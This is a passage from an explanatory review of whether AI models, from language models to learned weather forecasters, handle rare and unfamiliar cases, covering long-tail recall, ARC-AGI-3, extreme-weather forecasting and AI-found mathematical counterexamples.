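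The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to score 0.90 on the rural topic. Part of the gap may exist because it is harder to name ten relevant works when there are only 32. Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 avoids this problem, and it shows that the larger version recalled less-cited papers. The papers recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

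Better methods do not seem to substitute for size in recalling obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, down to the research fields of computer scientists with a few dozen citations. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time size grew by the same factor. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, although on standard benchmarks ability per parameter has been doubling about every three and a half months. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which would make the link with size look tidier than it is, but this filter is less likely to explain why newer models did not improve.

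A Google study suggests that the strongest models have many rare facts stored but cannot always recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text leading up to the fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the text, in several wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first show and, in reverse, which band played its first show at that club.

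The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least-read fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

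These results conflict with Li's less than they seem to. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is in nearly every developer's training data, probably more than once, while a minor researcher's field may appear in only a few documents. Large models can probably store Wikipedia easily by now, but still have difficulty storing everything else. However, Calderon and colleagues show that the simplest form of the theory is wrong about facts, because a model can have a piece of knowledge and still fail to use it. For facts a model has but fails to use, more reasoning may help more than more parameters.

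### What the theory leaves out

In the theory, every piece needs its own examples, but real models learn some of a rare piece from other pieces. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. Each model had to assign a higher probability to sentences like "the cat is sleeping on the mat" than to ones like "the boat is sleeping on the mat", using words that were common or rare in its own training text. Accuracy fell sharply for rare words. But when a word had appeared equally often in both collections, the models trained on the larger one did better on it, because the other text had helped them learn it. In the theory's terms, $\tau$ falls as a model learns more, so learning the tail may take less data than the table suggests.

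*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can handle new cases by combining rare examples it has memorised separately. For example, a network that had memorised an unusual handwritten 4 and an unusual handwritten 9 might be able to read a 49 that contained both.

Models can also look things up. Smith and colleagues recommend this for the rarest topics, where one retrieved document can help as much as a great many extra parameters. Retrieval helps more with facts than with skills, which models mostly have to learn in training. When Algayres and colleagues gave their models retrieved text along with the test sentences, most got better at the meanings of rare words but not at their grammar.

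Developers can also change the average itself by giving each example a weight, $w_i$:

$$L_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Giving rare cases larger weights makes errors on them count for more. Collecting more of them has a similar effect and can greatly reduce the total data needed. Suppose there are 10,000 pieces, $a$ is 0.5, and a model needs 100 examples of each. At natural frequencies, the rarest piece appears about once in 2.6 million examples, so the developer needs about 260 million examples. If the developer could collect exactly 100 examples of each piece, one million would be enough.

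Some evidence for this comes from chess. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment in which models trained on positions from human games solved more puzzles when the researchers sampled all positions equally instead of by how often people reached them. Their own study included checkers and Oware, a West African board game. In both games, the same late positions come up often but matter little to who wins. Beyond a certain size, larger networks became better at these positions, worse at the important early ones, and weaker players overall.

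Reweighting has drawbacks too. Someone has to know which kinds of case are rare and important, which is difficult when the group is hidden, such as patients without a chest drain. Extra weight, like repeated text, adds no new information, and it increases the effect of any wrong label on a rare example.

Sometimes it is enough to change the decision threshold without changing the training. A clinic that considers a missed cancer 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 1%. A model trained on log loss can estimate that chance, but when a cancer is rare, there are few cases for checking whether about 1% of the patients given a 1% chance actually have it.

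Of these methods, only transfer does much for a case with no precedent. If a pattern makes up a share $p$ of all cases, the chance that it is missing from $D$ random examples is $(1-p)^D$. When it is missing, there is no example to reweight. More data from the same source makes its absence less likely. But if the pattern did not exist when the developers collected the data, $p$ is zero, and that chance stays at 100% however large $D$ becomes.

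## Whether models can handle cases unlike their training data

Weather researchers know what a model's training data contain and can delete parts of them, so they can test directly how the model handles a case unlike any it has seen. Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check, so researchers test them by altering familiar questions or inventing new ones.

### Altered questions and longer puzzles

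For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple rewrote primary-school word problems. Scores fell when they changed only the numbers, and fell by as much as 65% when they added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average. A year earlier, in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule is the same in both cases, so a model that had fully learned it would have done equally well on both.

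In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles of gradually increasing size. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so seven discs take 127 and eight take 255. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that a Claude model solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight. Giving models the solution method didn't help. He thinks the results confirm what he has argued since his 1998 experiment.

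*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and that limits on answer length explain some of the failures. It adds that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, since solving the Tower of Hanoi means repeating the same simple procedure.

Random slips alone would not produce such a sudden collapse. If a model made slips at a constant rate and solved 75% of seven-disc puzzles, it should solve about 56% of eight-disc ones. The models may have stopped because the answer was getting too long, or lost track of the procedure. Either way, the puzzle is a poor test of novelty, because many programs that solve it are on the web. It mostly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake.

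Marcus himself raises another objection, that many people also fail with eight discs. He answers that people invented computers to do tedious things reliably, and that human-level AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal, but it is a higher standard than matching people.

### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to present solvers with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every blue shape falls until it hits a wall. A solver needs little outside knowledge because the rules use only basic ideas such as objects and counting, but memorising the answers to earlier puzzles doesn't help much.

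Making language models larger raised their scores on the first version only slightly. Models that answer without first working through the problem still scored poorly on it in March 2026. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, were the first to make real progress.

The second version is harder, but programs have now largely solved it too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the yearly competition's winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winning programs can all run offline, so they don't depend on the largest commercial models. According to Faisal, they succeeded by using symbolic reasoning and adapting to each puzzle during the test. This supports the view that new methods matter as much as size.

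ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with short turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. The ARC Prize foundation set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. This baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out people who gave up.

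Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often worked out what a single action did but not how the whole game worked. They sometimes abandoned correct ideas. They also sometimes kept wrong ones despite the evidence, which is how critics expect models to fail when they meet informative exceptions. By July the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only 7.78%.

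GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard test, at a cost of about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. When ARC Prize used OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's working between turns, Astra scored 99.9%, for about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also with the preserved working.

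The model's parameters were the same in both of Astra's tests, so the gap of more than 30 points came from what it could remember. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had already raised scores in a similar way. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games. The gain is a little overstated, because when a game went badly they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Developers can also practise on the public games. Still, Schema's result was not a fluke, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another harness, Tycho, that scored 100% on public games for $2,986.

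Marcus could fairly say that Schema works by adding the explicit symbols he has always asked for. But Astra did much of this without being told to. It developed a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, and it needed no separate program for writing down the rules. The results are strong evidence that a neural network can learn an unfamiliar rule from a little experience.

The games are weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar situations in general. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. A developer could also train a model on thousands of practice games in the same style. Keeping the test games hidden prevents the model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't reveal how much the model has practised this type of game.

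### Why learned weather models blur storms

Traditional weather forecasts come from computer programs that solve the equations of physics. Learned models instead predict the next few hours from patterns in past weather. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines old observations with a physics model. These learned models do very well on average. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, the leading European physics model, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

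The early learned weather models trained on squared error, which rewards predicting the mean. It also penalizes a model twice for forecasting a storm in the wrong place, once where the model put the storm and once where the storm actually is, but only once for forecasting no storm. Forecasters call this the double penalty.

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) uses a simple case to show why blurring pays. Let $Y$ be the actual departure from normal weather, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $X$ be a forecast with an average of 0, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with $Y$. The expected squared error is

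$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = s^2 - 2\rho s + 1 = (s-\rho)^2 + 1 - \rho^2$$

This is lowest when $s = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, the model scores best when its highs and lows are half as large as the real ones. Correlation falls as forecasts reach further ahead, so forecasts for next week are blurrier than forecasts for tomorrow.

Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that are each meant to be a possible outcome. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a European model trained with a score for the whole set, the continuous ranked probability score:

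$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, and $X$ and $X'$ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Lower scores are better. The second term rewards forecasts for differing from each other when the outcome is uncertain.

Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town, bringing winds of 40 knots if it hits and none if it misses. An ensemble in which every forecast is 20 knots scores 20. If half the forecasts are 40 knots and half are zero, the average error is still 20, but the score subtracts half the average difference between two forecasts, which is also 20. The result is 10, and lower is better. The score therefore favors including the full-strength storm, but this only helps if the model has learned what such a storm looks like.

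### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model trained only on weaker storms could forecast the strongest ones. They used FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model that takes relatively little computing to train. Lower air pressure means a stronger storm, so they deleted from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed almost all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

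Removing the strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, so the researchers also trained a version with the same amount removed at random but all the strong storms left in. That version forecast the Category 5 storms about as well as one trained on everything, although both made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms did much worse. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all pressure forecasts from the other two versions fell below 970 hectopascals, the researchers' threshold for Category 5, but this version kept Lee above 980 in every forecast. When the researchers started it with an already intense storm, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

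All the versions did about equally well on global weather and weak cyclones, so comparing their average errors would not have shown that one of them could not forecast the most dangerous storms.

The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, rather than all strong storms. A version trained without strong Western Pacific storms could still predict that storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 storms it did about as well as the version trained on the full data. A version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better than the one trained without any strong storms. The models had partly learned from storms in other oceans how a strong cyclone develops.

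Storms outside the tropics helped the model much less. It had seen plenty of them, often with pressure just as low, but they get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. The model could apply what it had learned from one storm to another only when both worked the same way.

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in the debate that a learned system can fail on exceptions while doing well on average, because they controlled the data and trained each version five times. However, they tested only one fairly small model. They expect other models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but nobody has shown that a much larger model would fail as badly.

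### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with HRES. They counted a record whenever the weather in one small area went beyond anything recorded there in the same month from 1979 to 2017. For 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave could account for many of the heat records.

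Most of the learned models beat HRES across all weather, but HRES forecast record-breaking weather better at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

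Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The learned models were trained to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one particular outcome. Even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low on days that turn out to be record-breaking, because those days are disproportionately ones that were hotter than the mean. HRES doesn't have this disadvantage. On record days in 2022, its forecast was above the average of its physics ensemble more than 80% of the time.

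They instead compared the physics ensemble with ensembles from two learned Google models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. They also tested the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction based on its past errors. The middle column of the table shows how much each improved on the uncorrected physics ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would occur three days later. The last column shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

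| Ensemble | Improvement in predicting heat records | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

This is a strong reply, because Zhang and colleagues had thought probabilistic models would probably have similar trouble with records, since they learn from the same history. For heat, that trouble did not make them worse than the physics ensemble. But Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, in a single year, and they say they have not ruled out limits on extrapolation. Blurring also may not explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results, because the gap was largest for short forecasts, which have the least uncertainty to average over. Part of that gap may come from checking HRES against its own estimate of the weather, though HRES also did better when both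 kinds of model were checked against that estimate.

Estimates of past weather differ on which heat records occurred. Wessel and colleagues checked their main results against the European centre's estimate of current conditions, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. Another estimate, ERA5, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. The learned models had no consistent advantage when checked against ERA5. Their advantage returned when they were checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but it was smaller, with improvements of 7–10% for forecasts three days ahead and 16–19% for forecasts twelve hours later.

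Cyclones remain difficult even for the newer models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics ensemble did, but its peak winds were too weak. This may be partly due to the training data, since ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds. FGN preserved most of the relationship between wind and pressure, so it had learned something about how cyclones work.

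High average accuracy in forecasting storm paths can also hide errors. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than physics models overall, but less accurately for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published studies in November 2026 and concluded that physics models still have the advantage on record-breaking events. But only a few of the studies covered such events, and almost all of those used models trained to minimize squared error. The review also excluded preprints. The advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears, at least for heat.

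A cold front in December 2022 shows how learning from typical cases can both help and hurt a forecast. Learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physics models did, possibly because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. But the learned models did not reproduce the extreme drop in temperature that made the front unusual.

Combining physics models with machine learning often works best. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics model gave useful predictions of the heaviest rain three days ahead. When Pangu-Weather, a machine learning model, supplied the conditions at the edges of the region, the lead time rose to eight and a half days.

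### What counts as unlike the training data

Zhang and colleagues treat a case as outside the training data if at least one measurement goes beyond its earlier range. This is close to Marcus's 1998 definition. The weather studies show that it can include cases it should exclude and miss cases it should include.

In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the training data for the region. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and a European learned model forecast it up to eight days ahead. Other researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. By contrast, FourCastNet's training data included pressures below 970 hectopascals in storms outside the tropics, but no tropical cyclone that strong.

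The definition also fails when each case has many measurements. Suppose each case has 1,000 independent features and the training set has 1,000 examples. A new case has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range on any particular feature, but about an 86% chance of doing so on at least one. By this definition, most ordinary cases would be unlike the training data.

It makes more sense to ask whether the training data contain anything that works the same way as the new case. Meteorologists can often answer that for a storm, but nobody can for a question put to a language model, because its training text is too large to read and usually secret. Even a search for the same words would miss a passage that makes the same argument about a different subject. Sun and colleagues could settle the question by removing the strong storms from the data and retraining, which took about a week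 on four graphics chips for each of 25 models. Doing the same with a leading language model would mean finding every relevant passage and then paying for another full training run.

The weather and ARC-AGI results conflict less than they seem to. FourCastNet could generalize from strong cyclones in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games, but it could try actions and adjust to the results, whereas nobody can experiment with a Category 5 hurricane before having to forecast one.

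## Whether machines find exceptions that change what we believe

In science, one case that does not fit a theory can matter more than thousands that do. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's elliptical orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allows. The excess is about 43 seconds of arc per century, or one degree in more than 8,000 years. Le Verrier blamed an undiscovered planet, which was reasonable because he had predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But astronomers searched for the new planet for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the excess.

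Correcting a discrepancy as small as the one in Mercury's orbit would barely reduce a program's average error in training. Over a century, the discrepancy shifts Mercury by at most one part in 4,800 of its distance from the Sun, and squaring the error reduces that to about one part in 23 million. A flexible program might instead adjust its formula to fit the discrepancy. The astronomer Asaph Hall did this by hand in 1894, when he suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. His change corrected the forecast for Mercury but did not explain the discrepancy. Critics expect machine learning to discard an informative exception as noise or make an adjustment like Hall's, when the right response is a new theory.

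Some informative exceptions are too large to ignore. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives an example from 1900, when established physics implied that a hot object would give off infinite energy at high frequencies. Max Planck solved the problem by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. Any measure of error would have exposed the failure without supplying the assumption that resolved it.

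In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026) thinks language models cannot take that step. In his view, they are good at induction (drawing a general rule from many cases) and are quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but neither method produces new assumptions. Einstein had little data to generalise from and, on Zahavy's account, got his starting point by imagining an observer in a falling lift. Zahavy therefore wants to give models simulated physical worlds. However, his argument relies heavily on this one episode, and nobody knows exactly how Einstein reasoned.

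### Flight and the case for contrary beliefs

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024) argue more broadly that a system that learns from data weights claims in proportion to the evidence, whereas new knowledge often starts with a belief that goes against the evidence.

Powered flight is one example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin agreed. Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Anyone who weighed this evidence would have given flight a very low probability.

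The Wrights studied why earlier attempts at flight had failed. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, watched how birds hold their wings in a turn, and built a wind tunnel, where they found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Felin and Holweg argue that the brothers started from the belief that powered flight was possible and used it to decide which data to collect. They conclude that a language model cannot do this, and so cannot generate new knowledge.

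The example is weaker than it looks because, as Felin and Holweg admit, they picked a case in which the contrarians were right, and it is hard to tell beforehand whether someone is deluded or ahead of their time. The Wrights also had better evidence than LeConte, who had mistaken a pattern among birds for a law of nature. People can also try something without expecting it to work. If an experiment costs $1,000 and has a 2% chance of producing something worth $1 million, its expected return is $20,000, so even someone who accepts the evidence that it will probably fail should run it.

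Several scholars replied in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays. Felipe Csaszar argues that people, too, learn only from the past, and that computers can find new ideas by searching huge numbers of combinations. He adds that computers need a clear signal of success to do this, which chess provides but business strategy mostly does not. Karim Lakhani notes that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research, and thinks most innovation recombines what people already know.

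Felin responds in the same collection that almost all combinations are useless, and that recombination does not explain how anyone picks the few worth trying. He also cites a 2025 study which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare major successes. This is good evidence that a tool can improve typical decisions and still miss the most valuable exceptions. But those tools based their predictions on records of past companies, and a model that can work through a new problem might not have the same fault.

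### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

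Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. A score that high still leaves room for errors some 2,000 times as large as the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

Their test works because a few examples fit many rules, so how a learner fills the gaps shows which rules it favours. In Newton's theory, what happens next depends only on the system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers briefly retrained the network on small sets of examples of a new task whose answers depended on the state, then checked its answers for other orbits. A network that had learned Newton's theory should give similar answers for similar states. Across 100 such tasks, this network often gave similar answers for very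 different states and different answers for similar ones.

They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet, then used a program that searches for a formula matching the network's answers. The right formula is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, so distance made no difference at all. When the researchers gave a model the true state, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

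Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They measured how often a network treats two such sequences alike:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two sequences of moves, $\phi$ gives the board each one leads to, and $\hat m$ is the retrained network's answer. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, and one with no such training scored 0.708. This complicates the earlier finding that researchers can read the board from inside an Othello network, because a network can contain that information without using it on a new task. Another of the networks, which had needed only legal moves in training, often got the board wrong but the list of legal moves right.

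The orbit result has a similar explanation. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so each followed a fixed ellipse that Kepler's rules were enough to predict. Like Marcus's even numbers, the training data fitted two rules equally well, and nothing in the loss favoured Newton's deeper law of gravity over Kepler's rules. The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without understanding causes, but it does not show that networks cannot learn causes. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up the failure by studying how such built-in assumptions affect what a transformer learns.

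### Counterexamples in mathematics

The best evidence against the critics comes from mathematics, where AI refuted several general statements in 2026 by finding exceptions to them. For example, Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an AI system showed that it can grow faster than that. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit study, considers the result a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching, Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. But Mullainathan adds that it drew on ideas already in the literature, and he does not compare it to Einstein's leap.

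OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released in September as *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, was also a counterexample. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must always continue to do so. The proof describes a flow whose speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

The Jacobian conjecture is the easiest of the three to check. It concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, no two nearby points end up in the same place. Under the conjecture, this is then true of any two points, however far apart, so the output always determines the input.

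A spiral ramp in a car park shows why that does not follow in general. Seen from above, nearby points on the ramp never overlap, but a driver who goes all the way round is directly above where they started. The conjecture was that maps of this simple kind never do the equivalent. In July an AI system found one that does:

$$\begin{aligned}
u &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
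w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the condition. But the inputs $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all give $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, which anyone can check with a calculator.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, says the map is extremely quick to check but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A general map of this kind has 360 coefficients, which must be chosen so that about 1,300 other quantities are all zero.

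Mathematicians have since worked out why the counterexample works. Tao explains that the map is essentially multiplication of polynomials. A cubic such as $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, so three inputs give the same output. He still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. The conjecture remains open for maps of two variables.

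These results refute the claim that a language model cannot produce new knowledge. They are weaker evidence that it can choose what to investigate, since mathematicians had posed all three questions long before. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

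Finding an exception also did not change the model's later answers about it. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that, a couple of days after the announcement, he asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and requested a source. The request was sensible, but someone had to tell Claude about a discovery that a Claude model had just helped to make.

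### When the model was right and the experts were wrong

Physics problems are another area where a model's answers can differ from people's. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra had been right in every such case. This is strong evidence of skill at calculation, but weaker evidence that a model can notice an anomaly, because Astra never saw the experts' solutions and the researchers spotted the disagreement themselves.

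Weaker systems made the mistakes that critics would predict. On a problem that adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 still used the five-dimensional formulas. Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper even though the question gave different data, a mistake it did not make without web access. Astra avoided both errors, so at least some such failures disappear in better models.

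The problem that no system solved was the one most like Newton's. It required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, whereas most of the others required deriving a result from a theory. Chandra and colleagues say it resembles inferring the physics behind slightly imprecise data. But this was only one problem, and its solution depended partly on a play on the wording.

They also note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that would not interest a physicist, and are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the first is too hard. They have not measured either weakness.

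### Noticing what nobody asked about

One valid counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture, but a measurement that disagrees with a theory may just be wrong. In 2011 physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. Most anomalies have dull explanations, so treating them as noise is usually right. A scientist has to choose the few that deserve years of work, and may not learn for decades whether the choice was correct. Training a model on problems with checkable answers gives it little practice at making such choices.

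Even after people notice an anomaly, they can disagree about what it means. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of an 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley. Light was thought to travel through a substance called the ether, and they expected the Earth's motion through it to affect how long light took to travel. They found no such effect. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide it. Einstein instead proposed special relativity, a different account of space and time.

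*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether an open model with 20 billion parameters could tell these two kinds of response apart. For each episode, the model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the theory. Three episodes were historical, including this one, and the researchers invented the other two.

| | Real names given | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
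| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Without the names, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing. It still got relativity right, probably because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Memory of the history can't fully explain why the names helped, because they also helped with the invented episodes, which had no history to remember. The names must also carry useful meaning. The model is small by 2026 standards, and the comparison included no people.

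This test still pointed the model to the anomaly. There is little direct evidence on whether leading models notice anomalies in messy data unprompted. In her essay in the collection by Chatterji and colleagues, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites work showing that language models are good at finding a particular item in a long text but surprisingly poor at noticing that something is missing. Noticing an absence is closer to spotting an anomaly unprompted, though the study dates from 2025.

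### A model that knows nothing after 1911

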